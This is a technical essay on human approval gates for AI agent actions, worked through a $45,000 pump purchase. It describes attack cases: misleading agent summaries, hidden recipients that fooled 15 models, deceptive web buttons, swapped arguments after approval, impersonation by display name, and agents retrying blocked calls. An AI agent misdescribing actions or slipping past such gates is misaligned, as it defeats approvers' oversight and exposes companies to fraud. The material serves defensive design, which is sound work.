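Suppose that each of three approvers answers in time with probability 0.9, and that an attacker controls each one's account with probability 0.01. Suppose also that these events are independent. The chance that at least k of n people answer, or that an attacker controls at least k of n accounts, is

```
P(at least k of n) = sum, for i = k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)
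```

where p is the probability for one person and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people from n. For two answers out of three this gives 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. The full comparison is:

| Approvals needed | Enough people answer in time | An attacker can approve an order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

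Requiring all three approvers to agree almost eliminates the risk of a forged approval, but more than a quarter of orders miss their deadline. It also gives each account a veto, so an attacker has a 2.97% chance of being able to block every order. Requiring only two of the three avoids most of the missed deadlines and most of the blocking risk.

These figures don't hold if the approvers share a system. If all three log in through one company sign-on service, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of controlling it, the chance that the attacker can produce all three approvals rises from 0.0001% to about 0.1%. If only two of the three approvals are required, the attacker's chance is about 0.13%. Requiring the third therefore reduces the risk by only 0.03 percentage points, while it lowers the share of orders approved in time from 97.2% to 72.9%. Shared systems also reduce availability. If the approvers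 rely on one notification service that is down 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them answers falls from 99.9% to 98.9%.

Three approvers who read the same misleading description may all make the same mistake, and the second may sign because the first did. Before relying on a quorum, the company should check whether one administrator can reset all the approvers' logins. It should also check whether one person holds two of the roles, because a treasurer deputising for the finance director still counts as one person.

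For the pump order, a single approver with a deputy is reasonable. If the two are independent, at least one answers 99% of the time, though an attacker then has two accounts to target. The company reserves the two-person rule for orders such as the $140,000 compressor, where a forged approval would cost more.

### Silence, absence and deputies

Silence must never count as approval. It shouldn't count as refusal either, because a refusal ends the request and silence only shows that the approver has not answered. The preprint *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) makes a related demand, that an explicit "I should not decide this" must be distinguishable from silence, a timeout or a failure. The system can treat the possible outcomes as follows:

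| What the governing system receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| Approval | Sends the answer to the enforcement point |
| Refusal | Closes the request and gives the agent the reason |
| "I should not decide this" | Excludes this approver and selects another |
| A question about the order | Asks the plant, and starts again at step 1 if the answer changes the order |
| Nothing by the deadline | Goes to the deputy, then to the next approver up |
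| A delivery error | Retries and alerts an operator |

One sample script in Microsoft's tutorial has no outcome for "still waiting". It approves transfers under $1,000 during business hours and rejects all others, giving the reason that they require manual review. According to a comment in the script, a real system should send those requests to a person and wait for an answer. If developers left the script unchanged, it would reject the pump order without anyone having reviewed it.

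Published deadlines vary widely. The code in Microsoft's tutorial denies an unanswered request after five minutes by default. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an unanswered expense claim prompts a reminder after four hours, moves to a manager after 24 hours and expires after seven days. Five minutes suits a user at the screen, but a finance director in a meeting would miss that deadline.

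The purchasing company can set time limits for its approvers by working backwards from the date it needs an answer. If Harlow Pumps' quote is valid for three working days, the director might have four working hours to respond, her deputy another four, and two officers one more day. An unanswered request would then close after two working days, leaving a day for the plant to try again or ask for a longer quote.

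The code has to enforce the deadline. Cloudflare's timeout example checks whether the wait returned an approval and raises an error if it did not. The basic example at the start of the page omits that check and processes the expense. If an expired wait returns an empty result, as the timeout example implies, code copied from the basic example would treat silence as approval. Some systems, such as the one in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, also have a setting for automatic approval, which the company must leave off for any action beyond the agent's authority.

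A deputy needs her own row in the authority table, with start and end dates and a limit no higher than the director's. She must meet the same conditions as the director, so she cannot approve the pumps if she asked for them. She also cannot appoint another deputy. The company should appoint her before the director leaves, because the limit would offer little protection if the agent or the person who wants the order could choose a stand-in during the absence.

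The governing system must also check the approver's status when she answers, because she may have lost her authority since the request went out. TYPO3's design rejects approvals from deleted or disabled accounts because they have no current permissions to check. If the director and the deputy both answer, the system should record the first valid decision and close the request to the other in one indivisible step.

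### Urgent actions and emergency override

When a request is urgent, the system should allow less time for an answer but still require the same level of authority. If a burst pipe floods the plant, the system can notify the director and her deputy at the same time, give them 15 minutes and accept the first answer. Ordinarily, it would give the director four hours to answer before asking the deputy.

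A person must declare the emergency. If an agent could declare one in response to a supplier's email with the words "price expires in one hour", outsiders could rush the company's approvers.

The company can add an emergency row to the authority table for cases where nobody with enough authority can answer in time. The row might let the plant's duty manager approve one order of up to $60,000 for equipment needed to prevent injury or flooding. The system would tell the finance director immediately, and she would review the purchase the next working day. The emergency row cannot permit an action that nobody at the company may authorise.

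The override also needs to work when the governing system is down. In the safest version, the duty manager bypasses the agent and phones Harlow Pumps to place the order herself. She or a colleague must then cancel the agent's suspended request. Otherwise the director may approve it that evening and duplicate the order, leaving the company with six pumps.

### Whether a higher approver may reverse a refusal

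Step 6 moves a request up to the next approver after silence but stops it after a refusal, because otherwise every refused order would get another chance. Suppose each of three approvers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad order. If the first refusal is final, the order goes through 10% of the time. If the request moves up after each refusal until someone agrees, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. *EP Authorization Receipts* enforces a similar rule, under which nobody can use a refused authorisation again.

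But approvers sometimes refuse good orders, and in most companies a senior manager may overrule a junior one. The two principles are compatible if reversing a refusal requires a new request. A person should make that request, not the agent, and the higher approver should see the first refusal and its reason. If the finance director refuses to approve the pumps because she thinks the plant already has spares, the plant supervisor can show two officers that the spares are the wrong size.

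When an order needs signatures from every level, the purchasing manager may refuse it even if she could not have approved it alone. The director can still approve it, but she should do so in an explicit decision that names the refusal and overrules it. If the order instead needs approval from two out of three people, the request stays open until a second person refuses. The remaining approvers should see the first refusal before they decide, since it may contain a fact missing from the approval card. Reading it makes their decisions less independent, but I expect a missed warning would harm the company more.

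### Storing and resuming a suspended action

A request that may wait two working days cannot depend on a running agent. The governing system has to save everything it needs to finish the job, which for the pump order might be:

```json
{
  "request_id": "REQ-7731",
  "action_descriptor": "stored separately, 3 pumps, USD 45000",
  "digest": "9f2c...41e0",
  "authority_table_version": 12,
  "requested_by": ["purchasing agent", "plant supervisor"],
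  "state": "waiting",
  "current_approver": "finance director",
  "answer_by": "2026-10-08T13:00:00Z",
  "next": ["deputy finance director", "two officers"]
}
```

A real record would also name the person who holds each role. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends saving the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences before notifying anyone, so that the reviewer can see all of it when she opens the request.

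AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, pauses an action and issues a task token that identifies the paused step. An approval application receives the token and shows the decision to the reviewer. When she answers, the application returns the token with a success or failure message, and the workflow continues accordingly. The application holds the credentials for returning the token, so the reviewer doesn't need direct access to the workflow. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the workflow moves to a separate state, which can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or block the action.

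Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months without keeping an agent running. Waiting inside the agent's own process is riskier. AWS's AgentCore Runtime, for example, ends the session after 15 minutes if the wait stops the agent from answering health checks.

A smaller system can save the suspended call as a file. *Governed tools and human review*, the documentation for a package in the R programming language, describes a checkpoint that one person can save and a colleague can resume the next day on another machine. The reviewer may approve the call, reject it or edit its arguments. Editing is convenient for fixing a misspelt address, but it creates a different action, so an edited call has to go back to step 1. For example, if the finance director changed the order from three pumps to eight, it would cost $120,000 and need approval from two officers.

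The file also shows why the system must check what it is about to run. Kodathala and colleagues audited agent runtimes and found that LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when a run resumes. The OpenAI Agents SDK compares the arguments with the approved ones and rejects the run if they differ. A company using LangGraph or Agno can add this check by keeping the digest outside the saved state and checking the arguments against it immediately before release.

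Even when the arguments match, the system must check that circumstances have not changed. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, an agent has approval to send a quiz to one student. Before sending it, the program confirms that the file is unchanged, that the student is still the only recipient and that nobody has attempted or published the quiz. If any check fails, the system must prepare a new request and "never silently stretch the old approval". For the pumps, the system should confirm that the quote still stands, the supplier is still approved and the plant has not bought pumps elsewhere.

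The governing system might also crash after sending the order to Harlow Pumps but before recording that it did so, and a retry could then place a second order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends saving the intended operation and an identifier for it before contacting the outside service. After a crash, a replacement process retries with the same identifier. The supplier's system must recognise the identifier and return the earlier result; otherwise, a person must find out what happened.

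Jarmak also distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. The company should therefore test that a refusal changes what the ordering software will accept, as well as what the screen displays.

### Human stages in Microsoft's ADR 0030

An architecture decision record is a document in which a software team sets down a design choice. Microsoft accepted ADR 0030, *Use an action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol*, on 11 June 2026 for its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that enforces policy on agents while they run, as Siddique (2026) describes it. Kodathala and colleagues, who tested the implementation, give an account of how it works:

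- The system computes a digest of the complete action and ties the approval to it.
- A language model may give advice, but its output cannot satisfy a stage that requires a human.
- Validation fails closed.
- The system consumes the approval when the action executes.
- It records events in a log in which each entry depends on the one before.

For the pump order, a model might compare the quote with past prices and recommend approval. The director can read that recommendation, but if she does not answer, the order stays on hold.

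One reason to keep the model out of the human stage is that the authority table doesn't allow it to approve $45,000. If its agreement could replace the director's, the company would in effect raise its automated spending limit from $5,000 to $45,000 without changing the table. A company that trusts software with that amount should raise the limit in the table.

The other reason is that models tend to fail together. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models from nine vendors to approve an email that secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's own description, which omitted the extra recipient, and all 15 refused when they saw a card built from the actual call. This was a single constructed case, but it shows that a quorum of 15 models can offer no more protection than one if they all rely on the same false description. A card built from the actual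 call would fix this failure, but it would not give the models authority to spend.

A model can still help if its advice only adds caution. The company could hold an order for a closer look when the model objects, and handle it as usual when the model agrees. Some good orders would then wait longer.

The design also needs a reliable way to confirm that a human answered. A demonstration function in a separate Microsoft tutorial automatically approves a $5,000 transfer and records `treasury-ops@company.com` as the approver, although nobody at that address has seen it. The code is marked as a demonstration, and a later example correctly labels its approvals as automatic. In a real system, the approver's name must come from an authenticated login or a signature, never from text the program fills in. ADR 0030 does not require the approver to sign the action, and it leaves the installing company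 to provide the approval screen and separate the approver's device from the agent's machine.

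## Keeping a request on its proper route

Rerouting is any change that sends a request to someone other than the approver policy requires. For the pump order, policy requires the finance director, then her deputy, then two officers. Sending the order to the purchasing manager is therefore rerouting, even if the cause is only a typo in the staff directory, but moving it to the deputy after four hours without a reply is not.

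A route can change in six places, and each needs its own safeguard:

| Where the route can change | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The request's own fields, such as the amount or a suggested approver | The governing system computes the route from the action descriptor and ignores the agent's account |
| The staff and role directory | Two people make each change, and the request stores the policy version behind its route |
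| Deputy entries | Two people make each change, and a deputy receives only orders within her limit |
| The notification channel | The message only announces the request, and the approver logs in to read and answer it |
| Timeouts | Everyone later on the route also has enough authority, and an outage stops the clock |
| Resubmission after a refusal | The refusal attaches to the action and follows it into later requests |

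Even with these safeguards, a company whose staff change jobs will misdirect some requests. The enforcement point therefore confirms, immediately before releasing the action, that the person who signed was entitled to approve it. A purchasing manager who receives the pump order by mistake can delay it but cannot validly approve it.

### Computing the route and fixing it

The governing system should choose the route from the action descriptor, which it builds from the call itself. Text the agent adds, such as "routine restocking, approver: purchasing manager", then has no effect on who receives the request. If it did, the system would resemble the confused deputy, a classic security problem that Tallam discusses, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of a caller with less. The governing system can release a $45,000 order and the agent cannot, so the agent must not choose its own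 approver.

The saved request contains this route and the version of the authority table that produced it, and neither should change afterwards. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on approvals for irreversible actions, describes a design that fixes the policy version when a request begins. Each approval step names the capability its reviewer must have. Only one trusted component can set the stored values, so the agent's software can read but not alter them. The company should store a digest of the table as well as its version number, since someone could edit the table without changing the number.

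Before it notifies anyone, the system checks the finished list of approvers:

- Everyone on the list may approve a $45,000 order, so authority never falls below what the order needs.
- Nobody appears twice, even under different roles.
- The list excludes the requester and anyone acting as the requester's deputy.

If the director and the treasurer are each other's deputies and both are away, the request could pass back and forth between them until it expired. Under the rule against repeats, it moves on to the two officers instead.

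Handing the task to another agent must not remove the approval requirement either. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a preprint, combines the rules of every agent and service on the call path, so if any of them requires approval for an action, the whole path does. If the purchasing agent passed the pump order to a logistics agent whose own rules did not require approval, the director would still have to decide on it.

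Emails and chat messages should only announce that a request is waiting. If the approver has to log in to the governing system to answer, a message sent to the wrong address goes unanswered rather than leading to a decision. Contact details should come from the directory, which should identify people by a permanent staff number. Kodathala and colleagues recount the *Agents of Chaos* case in which an agent reassigned administrative access after someone changed a Discord display name to the owner's. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email but then asked the possibly compromised account to confirm its own identity. Identity checks have to go through a different channel from the one in doubt.

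Timeouts need care because anything that keeps the director from replying, including an ordinary mail failure, changes who decides. When an approval times out, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) allows either terminating the action or continuing to hold it. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026), an independent researcher's account of his own identity service, instead describes progressively notifying a pool of approvers. A pool may produce a faster answer, but every member must be entitled to approve the order. The company should also pause the timeout while its notification service is down and record why each request moved on from the director.

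### The entitlement check at release

The enforcement point should check each approval rather than assume that the request took the correct route. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a preprint about coding agents, sets out a typical test. The signer must belong to a configured set of approvers. The approval must name the right target and the current version of the work, cover the action, and be fresh and unused.

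For the purchasing company, membership of a set is too weak a condition. The purchasing manager belongs to the company's set of approvers, but she may not approve $45,000. The test has to consider the signer and the order together:

```
entitled(signer, order) =
    order.total <= limit(signer)
    and the signer's row covers this kind of order and supplier
    and the signer did not request the order
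```

Now suppose that a fault lets the agent's own summary reach the routing step, and the summary gives the total as $18,000. The order goes to the purchasing manager, who may approve up to $20,000. She reads "$18,000", finds the price reasonable and approves. Two checks at the enforcement point could stop the order, depending on what she signed:

| What the manager's signature covers | Digest check | Entitlement check |
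|---|---|---|
| An $18,000 order | Fails, because the order about to run is different | Fails, because $45,000 exceeds her limit |
| The $45,000 order, although her screen showed $18,000 | Passes | Fails, because $45,000 exceeds her limit |

If her signature covers the $45,000 order, the signature, digest and single-use checks all pass, and only the entitlement check stops the purchase. That check works because the enforcement point takes the total from the order it is about to send to Harlow Pumps. If it took the total from the summary, it would compare $18,000 with the $20,000 limit and release the order.

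The order then goes to the finance director, a few hours late. The system should also alert an operator, because the wrong figure got past an earlier safeguard.

The entitlement check cannot detect a false figure when the true one is also within the signer's limit. If an $18,000 order appeared on the manager's screen as $12,000, the check would pass because she is entitled to approve either amount, so preventing the mistake depends on showing her the right order.

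### Why a valid signature is not enough

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key to sign a particular digest. The company must still establish whose key it is, through enrolment, and what that person may authorise. The purchasing manager's $20,000 limit, for example, still applies however strong the proof of her identity. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, separates control of a key from identity, and identity from organisational authority. MacGuire's service gathers evidence of identity from government documents, company logins and passkeys, but leaves each organisation that relies on it to decide what that evidence is sufficient for.

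*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an agent runtime, OpenShell, in which an approval given through Slack changes what the agent can reach. OpenShell doesn't check whether the approver is entitled to give that approval, so any dispute about their authority falls to the general law after the act. For the pumps, that could mean a dispute with Harlow Pumps over an order that has already shipped.

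The enforcement point must also find the right signer and the right order in the same approval. Suppose its records contain the manager's signature on the pump order and the director's signature on a $30,000 order for motors. A badly designed check might look for any signature on the pump order, then separately for any approval by someone with a sufficient limit. Both searches would succeed, although nobody entitled to approve the pumps had done so. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a preprint on authorisation at the moment of release, proves more generally that checking each claim separately can authorise the wrong effect even if every claim is honest.

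Authority can change while the order waits. In *Faramesh* (2026), a human approval updates the system's state, and the system evaluates the action again before deciding whether to release it. The second evaluation could use either the stored version of the authority table or the current one. If the company lowers the director's limit to $40,000 during the wait, she could approve the pumps only under the stored version. If the company instead raises the manager's limit to $50,000, the manager could approve them only under the current version.

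The safest rule is to require an approval that satisfies both versions of the table. A lowered limit then takes effect immediately, and nobody can get a waiting order approved by raising a limit. If no approver satisfies both versions, the system closes the request, and the plant can submit a new one under the current table.

### When misdirection causes only delay

*Guarded Commits* supports the main argument in a more general setting. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, an attacker who controls the agent or the software that coordinates it can block actions but cannot forge an approval. This holds only if the agent has no credential of its own for the action, such as a password for Harlow Pumps' ordering site.

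The evidence for this design is limited. A validator rejected synthetic workflows that lacked an approval step or had one of the wrong type, and the team replayed 271,035 recorded traces from public datasets. None of those traces contained proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the replay did not test whether a real system would catch a signer who had no authority to approve. The design also assumes that each approval step has one decision-maker and that the trusted components are honest.

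Delay alone can do harm. Harlow Pumps' quote lasts three working days, and it could expire if the request is repeatedly misdirected. For a flooded plant, a few hours may matter more than the price. The route safeguards are therefore worth having even if the entitlement check never fails.

The check also relies on a correct authority table. If someone changed the manager's limit from $20,000 to $200,000 before the request began, the check would accept her signature on the pump order. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026), a preprint on approvals for software deployment, demonstrates a related failure. An edit to a public repository's policy settings lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The file the approver had reviewed stayed the same, so a check on that file alone passed.

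The preprint's remedy is to tie an approval to the whole set of files that the run will read, including the policy. That would have required a new approval for about one in ten commits (saved sets of changes to the code). The purchasing company can include the table's digest in what the director signs, but this detects only later edits. If the false limit is already in the table, the director's signature covers it too.

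The company therefore has to control changes to the authority table, the directory and the deputy entries. Two people should approve any change that gives someone more authority, and neither should be the person who gains it. One person should be able to withdraw authority alone, because a mistaken withdrawal causes delay while a late one could let a bad order through. OpenShell similarly holds a policy change for human review if it would give an agent new access through its credentials. In Song, a review, not the author, determines when a specification of an agent's behaviour becomes official. The case for two-person control of a staff directory rests on this reasoning, not on measured results.

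A false deputy entry could give someone the director's $100,000 limit for a fortnight, so the system should not create entries from out-of-office emails. Whenever someone adds a deputy, the system should tell the director through her existing contact details so that she can object.

The rule about failed lookups applies to the directory too. If the directory confirms that the director's post is vacant, the request can go to an appointed deputy. If the lookup fails or returns an old record, the system should hold the request, because the director may still be in post.

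An entitled approver may also know too little about the order. Suppose the director has heard that the plant already owns spare pumps, but a mail failure moves the request to her deputy, who doesn't know this. The deputy has enough authority, so her approval passes the entitlement check even though the director would have refused. The system can reduce this risk by keeping every comment and question with the request as it moves, but it cannot remove the risk, because the entitlement check doesn't test what the deputy knows about the order.

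A check at release also can't undo disclosure. If a request to pay a legal settlement reaches the wrong manager, she learns the amount and the other party's name even though she can't approve it. The system should therefore check entitlement both before it opens the approval card and before release. The notification should contain a request number and a deadline, not the supplier, price or reason. Sometimes the reason for a delay is also confidential, as when a bank is investigating a payment, so the system may need to show the requester only that the request is on hold.

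### Refusals that follow the action

Agents often repeat calls that a system has blocked. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a preprint on automatic guardrails, counted 271 blocked calls by the small model Qwen3.5-2B for 141 distinct actions. When the system explained its refusals, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all the models tested, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. They also helped agents fix the problem, for example by obtaining a missing confirmation, in 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. These refusals came from software, and agents may respond differently to a human approver. Still, the results show that a repeated request can be ordinary behaviour and that giving a reason is worthwhile.

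If the finance director refuses the pumps, an identical second request should return her refusal without notifying anyone. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) states: "A denied request must remain denied in the final record". It also warns against recording a default approval when a decision is missing, after a placeholder error in its own experiment. A person may still ask someone higher up to decide, as described above, but the original refusal stays in the record.

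For perhaps 30 days after a refusal, any new request that matches the facts defining the purchase, such as the supplier, item and plant, should go back to the director with her earlier reason attached. Matching digests alone would miss some resubmissions, because changing the delivery date changes the digest. If the plant now asks for one pump at $15,000, the purchasing manager could normally approve that amount, but the director should decide again because she has already judged the plant's need for pumps. This also prevents a refused order from being approved in parts, which the running totals may not catch if the parts are small.

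The match should send the new request to the right person rather than block it automatically, because the director might approve the purchase after learning new facts. Broad matching could also send her an unrelated order from Harlow Pumps. Requiring the item and the plant to match as well as the supplier makes this less likely.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway merges identical retries and locks a requester out after three denials. Their tests use one approver at a time, so they do not establish whether a refused request could reach another approver. A company should test this by refusing an order, changing its delivery date and checking that the new request goes back to the person who refused the first one.

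### Provable Authority and reserved capacity

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol that combines an entitlement check with a hold on the money. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services. The protocol starts from a versioned record of the organisation's authority. For each person or agent, it lists a role, permitted purposes, limits, an effective period and whether a second approver is needed. Each amendment creates a new version, so an auditor can check what someone was allowed to do on a past date.

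In the paper's example, a finance director named Jane may approve payments up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. Her purchasing agent may make only much smaller payments, and only to approved vendors. When it proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a standard description of the payment and computes the digest.
2. It checks the organisation's authority record, the vendor's identity and the destination account.
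3. It provisionally reserves $50,000.
4. It asks Jane and the second approver to approve the same digest.
5. It checks policy and authority again and confirms the reservation.
6. It issues a one-time credential for this payment, which the payment software checks and consumes.

Blackburn and colleagues write that "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority", so a signature from someone without the necessary approval limit would not count at step 4, no matter how securely she logged in.

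The protocol treats the record of a grant as proof of what someone was allowed to do when the organisation made it, not as proof that the authority still exists. The system may rely on a saved copy of someone's status only for a limited time:

```
current time - time of saved status <= min(limit for this risk level, limit in the policy)
```

If the risk level allowed a copy to be 15 minutes old but the policy allowed only five, a nine-minute-old copy would fail, and the system would have to request the current status. High-risk payments, including those to a new payee, always need a live status check. *Mandato* similarly blocks actions when its information about revoked authority is too old. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a draft standard for agents in banking, claims that revoking an agent's authority immediately stops every pending action under it. This requires the revocation notice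 to reach the enforcement point before the action runs.

The reservation at step 3 has to last throughout the wait for approval. Suppose the plant's equipment budget has $60,000 left, with $45,000 of it reserved for the pumps, and a $30,000 order for motors arrives while the pumps await approval. Only $15,000 is available, so the motor order has to wait or use other funding.

When the director approves the pump order, the system must recognise that the order's $45,000 is already reserved. Otherwise it would compare the order with the remaining $15,000 and reject it. The preprint *Right to History* (2026) describes an execution system for agents that handles this by running an approved action through all its checks again, with a marker for the amount already held. The second pass also detects any permission that changed during the wait.

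A reservation can tie up money for a purchase that never happens. An agent that submitted many hopeless requests could tie up the whole budget, so the system should cap the total on hold and release each reservation on refusal or expiry. *Right to History* describes a system that instead keeps 20% of the reserved amount, counted in its own resource units, when a human rejects an action. This penalty discourages careless requests, but it can also penalize an agent for escalating properly. Because that system treats a timeout as a rejection, an agent could lose units just because the approver was in a meeting.

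*Provable Authority* contains worked scenarios but no test results. All five of its authors also contributed to a white paper by Tacl and colleagues, who class that paper's decision, reservation and one-time credential controls as "published protocol architecture". They list ChainIT's existing identity and payment products separately, as the platform's current foundation. Their rollout plan puts payments by agents in the last phase, after pilots with individuals and organisations. The plan includes a useful acceptance test, which requires that a payment cannot be executed if the authority behind it has been revoked or too few people have approved it. A prospective customer should ask ChainIT for the results of that test before relying on the design.

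## Showing the approver the action that will run

The finance director decides on the pump order from what her screen shows, so her approval protects the company only if the approval card shows the whole action and the enforcement point releases that same action. The protection fails if the card misstates the total as $18,000, an error the entitlement check won't catch, or if the card is right but a different order goes to Harlow Pumps.

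Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, a preprint on agents that operate a web browser, give an example of the first failure. A user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to a stranger's account. A confirmation based on the label asks whether to save a draft, and the user agrees. In words, the preprint contrasts two ways of writing the confirmation:

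```
usual:   description = f(button label, model's text)
needed:  description = g(true parameters of the action, user's instruction)
```

Whoever wrote the page can influence both inputs to f, since the label is on the page and the model reads the page before writing the other input. The inputs to g come from the user and from the form the browser is about to submit. A card built with g shows a transfer of 5,000 to the stranger's address, with a warning that the user never named this recipient.

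### From the tool call to the stored order

Kodathala and colleagues apply the same rule to tool calls in general. Their reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), is a gateway on a separate computer that checks every consequential call. For the pump order, a system built this way would take six steps:

1. Normalise the arguments, so that the same order always has the same written form.
2. Build the action descriptor from the normalised arguments.
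3. Compute the digest of the descriptor.
4. Store the descriptor where the agent cannot change it.
5. Draw the card from the stored descriptor.
6. After approval, execute the stored descriptor.

Normalising matters because an agent can write the same order in many ways. It might write the supplier as "Harlow Pumps" or "HARLOW PUMPS LTD", and the total as "45,000" or "45000.00". The system replaces the name with a number from the supplier register and the total with a whole number of cents. ASU also puts email addresses in lower case and replaces shortcuts to files with the files' real locations. Each tool accepts a fixed list of typed arguments, and the gateway rejects any call that includes others. A call may contain only one amount and one currency, so the card and the supplier cannot get different figures.

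After these steps, the descriptor for the pumps might be:

```json
{
  "tool": "place_order",
  "effect": "pay",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "S-0412",
    "item": "replacement pump",
    "quantity": 3,
    "total_cents": 4500000,
    "currency": "USD",
    "deliver_to": "Plant 2"
  },
  "targets": ["S-0412", "orders@harlowpumps.example"],
  "requested_by": ["purchasing agent", "plant supervisor"]
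}
```

The same data would have a different digest if a program wrote the fields in another order or used different spacing. ASU avoids this with a published standard that fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. Decimals often cause mismatches. Python writes 45000.0 where the standard requires 45000, and Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's implementation of ADR 0030 follows Python. Three of their five sample decimals would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch blocks a good order and does not let a bad one through, but writing amounts in whole cents avoids it.

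Normalisation can also remove differences that matter. Irshad and colleagues compare the approved payment with the outgoing one, ignoring spaces and capitalisation in the recipient and reducing the amount to digits. If a system kept only the digits, $450.00 and $45000 would look the same. Their comparison covers only the most important fields, such as the recipient and the amount, so a changed delivery address could pass. A digest of the whole descriptor would detect that change.

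In ASU, the agent receives only an identifier for the pending approval. When the agent returns the identifier, the gateway runs the descriptor it stored. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs, the gateway refuses the call. In scripted tests, attempts to replace the arguments after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and never under ASU. A browser agent can't rely on storage in the same way because the web page may change while the user is reading the card, so Irshad and colleagues inspect the outgoing request when the browser sends it.

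The same principle also works for actions that don't involve money. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes an employee who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. After the approver agrees, a separate service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the approved record and ignores anything the agent says about them.

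### A card for the $45,000 order

The finance director's card could contain the following lines. The right-hand column is for the designer and would not appear on the screen.

| What the card shows | Where the system gets it |
|---|---|
| **Order 3 replacement pumps for delivery to Plant 2** | Stored descriptor |
| **Supplier:** Harlow Pumps, number S-0412, with its full bank account number | Number from the descriptor, the rest from the supplier register |
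| **Order goes to:** orders@harlowpumps.example, and nobody else | Stored descriptor |
| **Total:** USD 45,000.00 (3 × 15,000.00), including freight and tax | Stored descriptor |
| **Cannot be undone:** once the order is sent, only Harlow Pumps can agree to cancel it | Record kept by the ordering tool's owner |
| **Why this needs you:** above the agent's $5,000 limit and the purchasing manager's $20,000 limit | Authority table, version 12 |
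| **Requested by:** purchasing agent, for the plant supervisor | Stored descriptor |
| **Earlier refusals of this purchase:** none in the past 30 days | Governing system's records |
| **Answer by:** 8 October 2026, 13:00 UTC, then your deputy decides | Saved request |
| Refuse / Approve / Ask a question / I should not decide this | Fixed by the designer |

The card shows the supplier's number and account as well as its name, because a name alone may not identify who gets the money. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in the sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. The signed approval covers the merchant's identifier, but the sample card shows the merchant's name instead, so two merchants could look alike on it.

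The approval card should list all recipients near the top. ASU treats every email recipient, account, web address and file path as a target, lists all the targets in the card's title, and flags any that the user has not dealt with before. If the order email had a second address in its copy field, the director would see both addresses first.

Two different actions must never produce the same approval card. In a test of the Model Context Protocol's software for asking users questions, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. This happened because the tool's server wrote the message and nothing required it to include the payment details. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive questions to a separate web page. ASU's developers address the problem by putting values in quotation marks with their types, and an automated test checks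 for different digests that share a card.

The program that draws the card must also treat every value as untrusted text. A supplier's product description might contain invisible characters that push the rest of the line off the screen, or a phrase such as "Verified by finance" that imitates one of the card's own labels. ASU shows invisible characters as visible codes, shortens long values and adds a button to expand them, and keeps argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section. The card could open the stored copy of a long attachment, such as the supplier's terms of sale, and the descriptor should include that file's digest.

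Irshad and colleagues make refusal the default button, so pressing Return without thinking does not make a purchase. They also draw the approval card in the browser's window frame, which a web page cannot alter. ASU instead sends the card to the approver's phone without passing it through the agent.

### Dynamic linking, the precedent from payments

The European payment rule described earlier is called dynamic linking. It requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the authorisation code match both. A 2018 European Commission regulation sets out the rule in its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The regulation also requires the bank to protect the information on the payer's screen, since a matching code does little to protect someone who saw the wrong payment details.

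In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the European Banking Authority explains how the rule applies when a payer authorises many payments at once. The payer should be able to check the full list of payees but doesn't have to open it, and the bank must link the code to every payee. An agent's approval card needs a stricter rule, because a single unexpected recipient may be the only thing wrong with the action.

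EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* lets a bank choose how to identify the payee, for example by account number. The bank may even leave some or all of that number out of the code's calculation if it still meets the rule's requirements. The person who submitted the question pointed out that some code-generating devices accept only digits, whereas many account numbers contain letters. An approval system that computes a digest can accept letters too and should include the whole number.

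Dynamic linking covers too little for most agent actions. If an order changed from three pumps to one at the same total, the link would stay the same because it covers only the payee and amount. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that shows only those two fields, leaving out details such as an email's text and extra recipients. They used a simulated approver that sometimes misses details. When the agent described its actions truthfully, harmful actions succeeded at a rate of 0.20 with this card and 0.06 with the full one.

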